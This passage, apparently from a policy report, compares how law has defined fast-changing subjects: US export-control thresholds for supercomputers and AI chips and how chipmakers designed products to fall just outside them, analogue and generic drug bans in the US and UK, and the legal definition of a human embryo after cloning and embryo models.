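Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. They were typical of specialised supercomputers, while clusters mostly used ordinary processors. The speeds are in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second), and the result is in "weighted teraflops". The new limit for Tier 3 was 0.75 weighted teraflops.

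A vector computer therefore reached the limit at about 0.83 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.9), and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.3). The Bureau based the threefold difference on a rough comparison of the two kinds of computer on a range of real tasks. It also considered measuring memory and the connections between processors, but decided that these measures would be hard to define or would require more confidential data from manufacturers.

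The new formula was easier to calculate and closer to what the government cared about, but it did not stop anyone from building a cluster. The Bureau acknowledged that Chinese clusters already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, and chose a limit that took them into account. GAO could not determine why officials chose 0.75, because they had not documented the steps. Of 29 computers that had needed licences since 2002, 28 no longer did. The limit also rose later, after the President sent Congress another report in February 2011.

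### The October 2022 rule on AI chips

By the 2020s the processors that mattered most for AI were graphics chips and similar accelerators, which developers link by the thousand to train a model. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted their export to China. Its main definition covered a chip that met both of these conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, was 4,800 or more
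- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip, can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 312 trillion 16-bit ones, and its score is 4,992 either way. Its connection speed was exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it narrowly met both parts of the definition.

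The second condition addressed the cluster problem by targeting chips that work well in large groups. But the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid them by selling a chip that failed either one. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. It then cut the connection speed of its next and much faster chip, the H100, and sold the result as the H800. The H800 scored more than three times the processing threshold but was still legal to export. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024.

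### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the condition about connection speed. It kept the threshold of 4,800 and gave the score a name, total processing performance. It also added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it had either

- total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or
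- total processing performance of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The density test deals with a manufacturer that splits a powerful chip into smaller ones. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would score only 2,496, but its area would also be halved, so its density would still be about 6.0 and the rule would cover it. Quarter-sized chips would score 1,248 and fall outside the rule, although a customer would have to connect four times as many.

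A lower band covered chips that exporters could ship only after notifying the government, which could then require a licence. It started at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, was just outside both:

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
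| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

The 2023 rule had some effect, since the H20 was much weaker than the H800 by the government's measure. But the H20 could move data to and from its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100. The rule did not measure memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when people run a finished model.

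### Memory speed and the 2026 licensing rule

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed or connection speed. That August the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed its licensing policy for exporting more powerful chips to China. It had previously refused applications by default. It began considering them case by case, subject to conditions, for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits, with the same processing score as the H800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

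The January 2026 rule left the 4,800 threshold in place, so exporters still needed a licence for an H200, but it changed their chance of getting one. A reader who followed only the definition would have missed this large change in policy.

### The rescinded control on model weights

The Bureau also tried to control AI models themselves. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold used in several American bills and statutes.

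The rule exempted weights that a developer had published openly. It also exempted unpublished models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when a better model was free to download. This would have tied the control to what was already available, as the Clinton White House had wanted to do for computers in 1999.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The definition was therefore never tested in practice, and it is unclear how officials would have decided which of two models was more powerful.

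### Frequent revision as failure or as maintenance

This history can be read as evidence that thresholds based on computing power don't work. Officials repeatedly raised the limit for computers because commercially available machines had exceeded it, and manufacturers designed chips to fall just below the limits for AI. It can also be read as evidence that a threshold for a fast-moving technology needs regular adjustment, as tax brackets do for inflation, and that officials made those adjustments without a new statute each time.

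The second reading seems right about the number itself. A limit left at 7,000 MTOPS would soon have required licences for desktop computers. By 2001 the system also handled very few cases. According to GAO, the Commerce Department received 16 applications that year for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15.

Officials erred by basing the revisions on what manufacturers were about to sell and hardly examining what a foreign military could do with it. A security limit that follows the market may stop serving its original purpose, unlike a tax bracket adjusted for inflation. Officials also kept using MTOPS for too long, until 2006, although the Stanford study had concluded in 1995 that it was a poor benchmark. One obstacle was that the 1997 law referred to composite theoretical performance by name. The Commerce Secretary told GAO in 2002 that replacing the measure would require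 changing the statute, but the administration eventually replaced it by rule after reporting to Congress.

For chips, the Bureau instead kept the figure of 4,800 and changed what that figure measured, only a year after the first rule. The change stopped further legal sales of the H800, but Chinese companies had already bought thousands of them.

Even careful revision can leave outdated limits in place. When the Bureau converted its limits to the new formula in 2006, one part of the regulations still had a threshold of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386, a chip from the 1980s. The Bureau kept this threshold and converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

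Export officials could also change their rules without consulting the public, which most regulators cannot do. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) took effect without a public comment period because American law exempts rules that involve military or foreign affairs. An agency revising a compute threshold in a domestic AI law would normally have to consult the public first, and one revision could easily take longer than the Commerce Department took to move from a limit of 12,300 to one of 20,000.

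## Drug laws that cover substances not yet invented

Drug laws have traditionally listed the substances they control, so a chemist who slightly alters a listed molecule may get a drug with similar effects that is still legal. Makers of recreational drugs have long exploited this, much as Nvidia designed its A800 chip to fall just outside an American export rule. In *Chapman & Ors, R v (Rev 1)* (2017), England's Court of Appeal described the process of adding substances to Britain's list as cumbersome, which encourages producers to invent new drugs or adjust old ones.

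To cover drugs that chemists have not yet invented, legislatures have tried banning any substance that is similar to a listed drug, belongs to the same chemical family, or has a drug's effects.

### "Substantially similar" drugs in the United States

In 1986 Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, aimed at underground chemists who tinkered with banned drugs. If people are meant to consume an "analogue" of a banned drug, the Act treats it like a drug in Schedule I, the most tightly controlled category. The definition has three clauses:

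- the substance has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II
- it has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug
- the seller claims or intends that it has such an effect.

The word "or" comes before the last clause, so on a plain reading any one of the three clauses is enough to make a substance an analogue. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado rejected that reading, which would have made caffeine an analogue because of its effect, and powdered sugar an analogue if somebody sold it as cocaine. An earlier House bill had put "and" after the first clause, but the final Act dropped the word without explanation. The judge held that an analogue must have a similar structure and either a similar effect or a claim of one. Several other courts reached the same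 conclusion, according to a later appeals ruling on FindLaw.

The defendants in *Forbes* had allegedly sold alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET), which the drug company Upjohn had marketed as an antidepressant in 1960 and later withdrawn because of its side effects. Anyone could still buy it by post from chemical suppliers. The government argued that AET's structure was substantially similar to that of two banned hallucinogens. One chemist from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agreed, because all three belong to the same chemical family. Another DEA chemist disagreed after looking at a different part of the molecule. Scientists in the field had no shared method for deciding whether two structures were substantially similar.

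Federal prosecutors declined to charge Damon Forbes over AET in 1990 because of this disagreement, and Forbes obtained the documents showing why. In 1992 the same office charged him for the same conduct. The judge dismissed the case under the vagueness doctrine, because the definition gave the defendants no fair warning and let prosecutors enforce it arbitrarily. The next year the government added AET to Schedule I by name, which ended the argument over it.

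The *Forbes* ruling applied only to AET, and other courts have generally upheld the Act. In a decision published on Justia, an appeals court ruled against defendants who relied on *Forbes*. In *United States v. Klecker* (2002), a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia cited the rule that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it is vague for others. Courts therefore have to consider vagueness one compound at a time, and a ruling on one compound may not settle the next case. In the *Galecki Cert. Petition* (2024), defendants were still asking the Supreme Court whether the Act was too vague as applied to XLR-11, a synthetic cannabinoid, 38 years after Congress passed it.

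### What a seller has to know

The Supreme Court considered the seller's state of mind in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. Some labels read "not for human consumption", and others stated that the product contained no analogues of various listed drugs. The trial judge did not tell the jury that it could convict McFadden only if he knew the powders were controlled.

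The justices held that prosecutors must prove such knowledge and can do so in two ways. They can show that the defendant knew the drug laws covered the substance, even if he did not know what it was. Or they can show that the defendant knew what the substance was and which features made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court added that a knowledge requirement makes a law less vague in practice and limits prosecutors' discretion.

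Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a substance's identity should be enough. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, was a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

The knowledge requirement does more to protect an innocent courier than to clarify the definition. If a seller copies the statute's wording onto a label, that is good evidence that the seller knew about the law. But a seller could know the exact chemical structure of AET and still not know whether it was "substantially similar" to a banned drug's, since the DEA's own chemists disagreed about that.

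### Britain's chemical families

British law bans some drugs through generic definitions, which describe a chemical structure and cover every compound that fits it. The structure is used as a stand-in for a compound's effect on the brain. The government has used this method since 2009 against synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis and are often sold as "Spice". It had to widen the definition in 2013 and again in December 2016, because manufacturers kept finding compounds outside it.

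*Circular 009/2019* (2019), a Home Office notice, sets out the 2016 wording. It starts from one known cannabinoid and divides the molecule into four linked parts. It then lists permitted replacements for each part. Counting the original versions, there are 11 options for one part, 8 for another, 6 for the link between them and 19 for the remaining part, which gives

11 × 8 × 6 × 19 = 10,032 combinations.

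Some of those options are whole groups of structures, such as carbon chains of any length. The 2016 text also allowed almost any small chemical group to be attached to any of the four parts. It therefore described vastly more than 10,000 molecules, most of which chemists have presumably never made.

That breadth was deliberate, but it also brought in substances unrelated to Spice. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which advises the British government, first proposed the definition in November 2014. *Further advice on the third generation synthetic cannabinoids* (ACMD, 2016) reported that the draft unintentionally covered two drugs already banned in a stricter class and zafirlukast, an asthma medicine. The ACMD (2016) recommended further changes that July. When the definition became law, it exempted 12 compounds by name, including atorvastatin, one of the most widely prescribed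 cholesterol medicines.

The drafters could exempt only compounds that somebody had thought to check. Three pharmaceutical companies, which keep large libraries of molecules to test as possible medicines, gave evidence for the ACMD's *Considerations of barriers to research* (2021). They reported that the 2016 definition had multiplied the number of controlled compounds in their libraries by between 8.5 and 150. Companies were storing between 6,000 and 13,000 compounds that the law treated as synthetic cannabinoids, many of which did not activate the brain receptor that produces the high. Researchers needed a licence to work with any of these compounds, and getting one took about a year, a large part of a typical three-year university grant.

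In November 2019 the government restricted which extra groups a covered molecule could carry. This cut the number of controlled compounds in the companies' libraries by as much as 60% to 91%, though some harmless ones remained. The ACMD considered limiting the definition to compounds that activate the receptor, but decided this would be impractical to write into law. It instead recommended easier rules for research organisations, which would have changed the duties attached to the definition but not the definition itself. For example, these organisations could have used samples of up to 100 milligrams of most such compounds without a licence.

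Generic definitions can also be too narrow. The ACMD has reported on cannabinoids that the definition still missed. When it drafted a definition for nitazenes, a family of powerful opioids, it noticed that chemists might develop variants of one compound that the draft would not cover. It recommended wider wording before those variants appeared.

### Fentanyl-related substances

The United States uses the same technique for relatives of fentanyl, the synthetic opioid. Officials temporarily placed the whole class in Schedule I in February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The temporary control lasted until the US Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made it permanent on 16 July 2025.

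The Act defines a fentanyl-related substance by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. According to the compiled text on govinfo, some of these allow any member of a large chemical group to replace the original part. The definition excludes substances that the law already lists separately. Prosecutors do not have to prove any effect on the body, so a substance that meets the definition but has no effect is still in the same schedule as heroin. Defining the class by structure means juries do not have to weigh arguments about similarity, but it also relies on structure to predict danger across a very large class.

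### Britain's ban on psychoactive effects

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 uses a mainly functional definition. It covers any substance that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. A molecule invented tomorrow meets the definition if it has such an effect, whatever its structure.

Coffee and wine do too, so the Act exempts alcohol, nicotine and tobacco, caffeine, food, medicines, and drugs controlled under Britain's main drug law, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Ministers can add or vary exemptions with Parliament's approval after consulting the ACMD, but they can delete only those they added.

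The offences narrow the law further. Possessing a substance in order to supply it is an offence only if the person knows or suspects that it is psychoactive and intends somebody to consume it for that effect. A shop can therefore sell glue for mending furniture. Possession for personal use is an offence under the Act only in prison. The maximum sentence for supply is seven years.

Proving a substance's effect can take work. Forensic scientists have to match a seized powder to a reference sample, and if nobody has tested the compound before, the police have to decide whether to commission tests. Under a generic definition, the scientists need only identify the molecule.

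### Nitrous oxide in the courts

Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was one of the drugs Parliament intended to cover, but it is also an anaesthetic and the propellant in whipped-cream canisters. In 2017 two prosecutions over sales at music festivals collapsed because the gas seemed to fall under the exemption for medicines. Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office will continue to pursue hippy crack cases* reports that the prosecution's own expert took this view in one case and the judge did in the other.

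Four people convicted over nitrous oxide then applied to appeal. One had 13,800 canisters in a storage unit and said most of his stock was for a catering business. In November 2017 the Court of Appeal explained that the exemption used the EU law definition of "medicinal product", which requires a benefit to health. Canisters made for whipping cream and sold for fun did not meet that definition, so the same gas could be a medicine in a hospital but a banned substance at a festival.

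The applicants also tried to introduce a paper by the drug researcher David Nutt, who argued that nobody had proved that nitrous oxide was psychoactive within the meaning of the Act. He thought it might work indirectly, partly by relaxing blood vessels. The judges refused to admit the paper and pointed out that the definition does not distinguish direct from indirect effects. In August 2018, in *R v Rochester*, the Court of Appeal rejected a direct challenge and held that nitrous oxide can produce a psychoactive effect and is subject to the Act.

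Sellers had meanwhile received conflicting information about the law. Crimeline's *Halpin [2019] EWCA Crim 892* summarises the case of a man caught with 1,709 canisters at a festival in September 2017. He said news of the collapsed trials had led him to believe the gas was not covered. He waited for the *Rochester* judgment and indicated guilty pleas two days later. The sentencing judge did not reject his account, but noted that the gas had been illegal for more than a year.

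### The Home Office's 2018 review

The Act required the government to review how it was working after 30 months. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Police forces reported that 332 retailers had stopped selling new psychoactive substances and that 31 "head shops", which specialise in drug paraphernalia, had closed. The police made 492 arrests by December 2016 and 989 seizures by March 2017. There were about 270 prosecutions. Use of the new drugs fell considerably among adults, mainly among those aged 16 to 24.

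The review had no comparison group, because the ban took effect nationwide at once. Some shops had also closed before the ban began. The Home Office acknowledged that street dealers had replaced shops as the main source, that use in prisons remained widespread and that new substances kept appearing. It suggested that chemists might still want to avoid the heavier penalties of the 1971 Act or the drug laws of other countries. It found no apparent change in nitrous oxide use.

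Burgess (2021), in *An Evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, argues that the Act failed in most of its aims and that the government judged it favourably by concentrating on open sales. There is strong evidence that the shops stopped selling, but the Home Office's findings on new substances make it much harder to show that the Act ended chemists' efforts to stay ahead of the law.

Barristers at 2 Hare Court (2017) called the definition "both unhelpfully vague and overly inclusive". The courts have still applied it to every substance in the challenges the review describes, including several synthetic cannabinoids.

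### Why Parliament named nitrous oxide

On 8 November 2023 nitrous oxide became a Class C drug under the 1971 Act, which lists the drugs it controls. The Home Office attributed the ban to the gas's effects on individuals and communities and to concern about how many people used it (*Control of nitrous oxide under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*, 2023). The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) had advised against the change.

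*Rochester* had already settled that the 2016 Act covered nitrous oxide, so naming the gas mainly added penalties. It became an offence to possess the gas for unlawful inhalation, with up to two years in prison for serious repeat offenders, according to the College of Policing's *Policing drugs*. The maximum sentence for dealers doubled to 14 years. Caterers and hospitals still needed the gas, so the possession offence had to depend on what the person meant to do with it.

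### Fair notice, keeping pace and cost

The three techniques give different results for the same substances:

| Substance | US Analogue Act | UK cannabinoid definition, 2016 wording | UK Psychoactive Substances Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Not covered, because of its structure | Not covered | Exempt |
| Atorvastatin | Not covered | Exempt by name | Exempt as a medicine |
| Inactive molecule in the cannabinoid family | Not covered, unless sold as a drug and similar in structure to a listed one | Covered | Not covered |
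| New cannabinoid outside the family | Open to argument | Not covered | Covered, if tests show an effect |
| Nitrous oxide for recreational use | Not covered | Not covered | Covered until November 2023, then exempt because the 1971 Act controls it |

Generic definitions give the clearest notice, but mainly to chemists with specialised software. Only one of nine universities that answered the ACMD had such software. A festival dealer would probably find the 2016 Act easier to understand, since the dealer sells the product for its effect. The Analogue Act gives the least notice, because there is no agreed way to measure similarity.

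The 2016 Act's effect-based definition kept pace best, in the sense that it covered new drugs immediately and Parliament did not have to amend it for each one. Britain still moved many substances to the 1971 Act, which imposes heavier penalties, once it had evidence of their harm. It moved 29 in June 2017.

Americans were still litigating the meaning of "substantially similar" decades after 1986. Courts settled the main disputes over nitrous oxide a little over two years after the 2016 Act took effect, though some trials failed in the meantime. Generic definitions shifted much of the burden from courts to laboratories, where researchers had to get licences for compounds that nobody was abusing.

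These definitions also have to be more precise than the size limit for nanomaterials or the "[nano]" label, because people can go to prison for misreading them. American courts demand more precision from criminal laws than from most business regulation, and they resolve remaining doubts in the defendant's favour. Both rules would apply to proposed criminal bans on superintelligence. A knowledge requirement can help such a law survive a vagueness challenge, but *Forbes* suggests that the law will be hard to enforce against a borderline case if the government's own experts cannot agree on whether the definition covers it.

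## The human embryo in law after cloning and embryo models

Unlike drug definitions, which go out of date because chemists look for ways around them, Britain's definition of an embryo went out of date because scientists made animal embryos by a method that Parliament had not thought possible. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and also covered an egg in the process of fertilisation. Fertilisation was complete when the egg had become two cells. Creating or using an embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), was a crime.

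### Cloning without fertilisation

In 1996 scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep. They removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg. They then used electricity to fuse the emptied egg with a cell from another sheep's udder, and chemical signals made the fused cell start developing. A human embryo made this way would be alive and human, but its fertilisation would never be "complete" because the process uses no sperm and the egg is never fertilised.

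The drafters of the 1990 Act foresaw cloning and tried to ban it, but they expected a different method from the one used to create Dolly. The Act prohibited the HFEA from licensing anyone to replace the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* points out that the Dolly technique replaces the nucleus of an egg, so strictly speaking the ban did not cover it.

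### The High Court ruling and the emergency statute

The government had assumed since 1997, on a barrister's advice, that the Act covered cloned embryos. Bruno Quintavalle challenged this in court for the ProLife Alliance, which opposed both cloning and destructive research on embryos. Pattinson and Kind (2017), in *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*, explain that the group wanted a ruling that cloning was unregulated because it hoped to force Parliament to pass a complete ban.

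On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane ruled for the Alliance. He accepted that "embryo" was a natural word for the cloned organism, at least from the two-cell stage, and that the government had a "powerful case". But he held that the Act covered only embryos created by fertilisation. Unless an appeal succeeded, anyone in Britain could clone a human embryo without a licence, whether for research or to produce a baby.

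The government brought an emergency bill to the House of Lords 11 days later, and the Lords passed it that day without amendment, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of debates. Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill [Lords]* shows that the Commons took it up three days later. The bill became law on 4 December.

The Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. The health minister, Lord Hunt, said the bill avoided the word "cloning" because it meant different things to different people in a fast-moving science. The drafters instead named the one permitted method and banned all others, including any not yet invented. This process-based definition suited a legislature that wanted to stop every new method until it had considered each one.

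The haste left gaps in the bill. Baroness Knight, a Conservative, objected that it did not ban placing cloned embryos in animals or artificial wombs, and that it did not define "embryo" even though the court case had just been decided on the meaning of that word. Lord Hunt replied that the bill was deliberately narrow and that further legislation would follow if the government lost its appeal.

### The House of Lords' reasons in 2003

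The Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 16 January 2002 and reversed Crane's ruling two days later, according to ICLR's *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2002). In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously agreed that the Act covered cloned embryos.

Emily Jackson, a legal scholar and HFEA member, explains the judges' reasoning in Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*. The statutory definition of "embryo" contained the word "embryo", so Parliament must have taken the ordinary meaning for granted and limited it with the words "live" and "human". The judges read "where fertilisation is complete" as identifying when the law began to protect an embryo, not how it had to be created. Parliament could not have meant to exclude unfertilised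 embryos in 1990, because nobody then thought they were possible.

The point about timing is a little strained, because the Act also covered eggs still being fertilised. The stronger argument is that Parliament wanted to regulate all human embryos outside the body and would have had no reason to leave some of them uncontrolled.

The Alliance also argued that if the Act did cover cloned embryos, its ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus made cloning unlawful even with a licence. The judges rejected this too. They read the ban literally, although they had not read the definition that way, so cloning for research remained legal under licence. The ruling angered some opponents. The Progress Educational Trust article *Shoddy judgement from law lords* objected that the definition now included any human embryo that science might ever create, such as one made by merging two eggs.

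### Purposive interpretation and its limits

The Lords used purposive interpretation, in which a court reads a provision in the light of what the legislature was trying to achieve, instead of by its words alone. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, argued that a purely literal approach would make drafters try to provide for every contingency and could still defeat Parliament's aims. But he thought the method had limits. An Act about dogs could apply to animals that people only later came to regard as dogs, but not to cats.

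To decide whether a statute covers a new invention, Bingham used two tests from a 1981 case about abortion. A court may extend the statute if the invention belongs to "the same genus of facts" as the things Parliament had in mind, or if the statute has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfil. Lord Wilberforce, who devised the tests, added that judges must not fill gaps by asking what Parliament would have done had it known.

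Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, argues that the Lords broke that last rule, because a cloned embryo was clearly outside the words of the Act and the judges in effect rewrote them. Lord Steyn came close to admitting this. He considered adding "if it is produced by fertilisation" to the definition, but preferred to treat the awkward phrase as illustrative. Kelly replies that ignoring words changes a statute as much as adding them.

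Extending a definition in court can leave people without fair notice, because rulings normally apply to past as well as future conduct. A scientist who cloned an embryo in December 2001, relying on Crane's judgment, might have learned in January that it had been a crime. It is also hard to predict when judges will extend a definition. In a later tax case brought by News Corp, the Supreme Court refused to treat digital editions as "newspapers" under a law first passed in 1972, although they served much the same purpose.

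The result in *Quintavalle* was probably right, because the statute's purpose was unusually clear and the alternative was no regulation. A drafter can't count on both conditions. The EU's Court of Justice also relied on purpose in its 2018 ruling on gene editing, but used it to narrow the meaning of a broad word.

### The 2008 rewording

The next gap in the law appeared within a few years, when researchers wanted to put human DNA into animal eggs. The House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report* recorded doubts about whether the 1990 Act covered the resulting hybrids, and said the HFEA had repeatedly asked Parliament to decide.

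Parliament revised the definition in 2008. *Amendments of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* drops the reference to complete fertilisation and defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", including an egg undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". Hybrids got a separate category, "human admixed embryo". The new definition is circular and leaves "embryo" itself undefined, but it no longer gives a reason to exclude cloned embryos.

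Parliament also gave ministers the power to widen the definition of an embryo without a new Act, in response to developments in science or medicine. They can't use this power to narrow it. The 2001 ban on implantation became part of the main Act, which still allows only embryos made from eggs and sperm to be placed in a woman.

### Embryo models in Britain and Australia

The 2008 wording still assumed that an embryo begins as an egg. Scientists can now grow stem cells, which can turn into many other kinds of cell, into structures that resemble early embryos. These embryo models need no egg or sperm. Fleischer (2024) notes in *‘No nameless horrors’* that some models have developed a heartbeat and traces of blood. Researchers hope to use them to study miscarriage, infertility and the safety of medicines in pregnancy.

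The HFEA holds that embryo models are not human embryos under current law, and that the law does not allow their use in treating patients. That seems right for today's models, but it may not be right for later ones. If a model became almost indistinguishable from an embryo, a campaigner could cite *Quintavalle* to argue that how it was made is irrelevant.

Australia's definition is much more specific and has had two branches since 2006. One covers embryos made by fertilising an egg with sperm. The other covers a distinct entity produced by any other process that starts organised development, if it has a human genome (even an altered one) and the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears. The streak is a line of cells that forms at about 14 days and marks where the body's main axis will be. Both branches cover only the first eight weeks of development.

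The second branch, a functional definition, covered a technology that did not exist in 2006. In 2021 a team led from Monash University announced that it had used reprogrammed adult skin cells to make "iBlastoids", which are models of a five-day-old embryo. The licensing committee of the National Health and Medical Research Council, which regulates embryo research in Australia, decided that iBlastoids were human embryos in law, so scientists there need an embryo research licence to make them.

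The Australian definition kept up with the technology, whereas the British one left the question open. But the Australian result was not obviously a success. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, says this kind of legal interpretation has "effectively halted" embryo model research in Australia. It considers embryo regulation disproportionate for models and unlikely to address the particular ethical questions they raise. Fleischer disagrees and wants Britain to regulate models under the 1990 Act.

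### The 2024 code and the state of reform

British researchers have a voluntary code instead. Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, and the Progress Educational Trust, a charity, published it in July 2024. It sets up a committee to review projects and rules out transferring a human embryo model into the womb of a woman or an animal. It has no equivalent of the 14-day limit on growing embryos, so researchers have to justify how long each experiment lasts. Progress Educational Trust's *First dedicated guidance for embryo model research published by experts* reports that the code is meant to be reviewed regularly to keep it up to date.

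The Nuffield Council doubts that a voluntary code will be enough in the long run, particularly if embryo models develop features such as the capacity to feel pain. It wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, ban implanting models for reproduction, and create a "regulatory sandbox" where officials can try lighter rules. A separate category seems the best option, since it would let Parliament regulate models without first deciding whether they are embryos.

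Progress has been slow. The HFEA proposed changes to the Act in November 2023. In July 2025 a minister said in a written answer that the government had made no formal assessment of how to regulate models (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). On 4 June 2026 the House of Lords debated whether fertility law was adequate (Hansard, 2026). The Nuffield Council was still calling for its three changes that month.

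In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended raising the limit for real embryos from 14 days to 30. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the philosopher Anna Smajdor points out that when lawmakers adopted the 14-day limit, nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than a few days. The rule hardly restricted scientists until they could break it, and then they began asking for a longer limit.

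### Testing for potential

In *Modernising fertility law*, the regulator HFEA gives the embryo's potential as the reason for treating it differently from all other human tissue. Australia's definition is based on potential, so it has the advantage of coming close to the feature that lawmakers care about without needing a proxy such as fertilisation.

Finding out whether something has that potential is difficult. Suppose an Australian scientist believes that a new model is not an embryo. The direct test is to grow it and see whether a primitive streak appears. If one does, the model was an embryo, and the scientist has committed a crime by creating it without a licence. If none appears, the model may have lacked the potential, or the conditions in the dish may have been wrong. The scientist could apply for a licence first, but that means treating the model as an embryo, and even a licensed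 scientist has to stop at 14 days.

The problem is worse if the legal definition depends on the potential to become a baby. The decisive experiment would be to place the embryo model in a woman's womb, which the law exists to prevent. (Capability tests for AI models similarly come too late, because developers can run them only after training.) Regulators have to use indirect evidence, such as which genes are active in an embryo model or how animal versions behave. In 2023 researchers in China reported transferring monkey embryo models into female monkeys. Some of the females showed early signs of pregnancy, but no fetus developed. Regulators can't infer much from that result about what a better human model could do.

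"Potential" also depends on how much help is allowed. A skin cell can become part of a cloned embryo if a scientist fuses it with an egg whose nucleus has been removed, but nobody thinks every skin cell is an embryo. The definition needs to separate what a thing can do by itself from what a scientist could make it do.

### The EU patent rulings

The EU's Court of Justice faced this problem in patent law. A 1998 directive bars patents on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos but does not define "embryo". The German scientist Oliver Brüstle held a patent on nerve cells derived from embryonic stem cells, and Greenpeace challenged it.

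In *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (Case C-34/10), decided in October 2011, the Court defined "human embryo" broadly. The term covered every fertilised human egg, cloned embryos, and parthenotes, which are unfertilised eggs stimulated to divide. The Court reasoned that all of these could begin the process of developing into a human being. It also ruled that inventions requiring the earlier destruction of embryos could not be patented, even if the patent application didn't mention that destruction.

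The Court considered parthenotes again three years later. International Stem Cell Corporation, an American company, wanted British patents on stem cells taken from them. It argued that a parthenote starts to divide but can never become a baby, because some genes needed for development work only in the copy inherited from the father. In *International Stem Cell Corporation* (Case C-364/13), decided in December 2014, the Court held that an unfertilised egg counts as an embryo only if it has the "inherent capacity" to develop into a human being, so beginning to develop was no longer enough. The British court had to decide, in the light of current scientific knowledge, whether parthenotes had that capacity.

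The word "inherent" excludes a capacity that depends on outside help. In 2004 scientists in Japan produced a living mouse from two eggs and no sperm, but only after altering its genes. The company had amended its applications to exclude such alterations, so the Court could consider unaltered parthenotes.

The different definitions give these results:

| Entity | UK 1990 Act, as the High Court read it | UK since 2008 | Australia | EU patent law since 2014 |
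|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilised egg | Embryo | Embryo | Embryo | Embryo |
| Cloned embryo | Not covered | Embryo | Embryo, if it can reach the primitive streak | Embryo |
| Parthenote | Not covered | Probably an embryo | Embryo, if it can reach the primitive streak | Not an embryo, on current knowledge |
| iBlastoid | Not covered | Not an embryo, in the regulator's view | Embryo | No ruling |

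The 2014 EU test was workable for parthenotes because biologists could explain why they fail to develop, without anyone having to attempt a pregnancy. Biologists have no comparable explanation for embryo models. None has yet developed very far, but scientists are trying to make them more complete. A court that applied the test to a model would have to predict the results of future research, and its answer might hold only until the models next improved.

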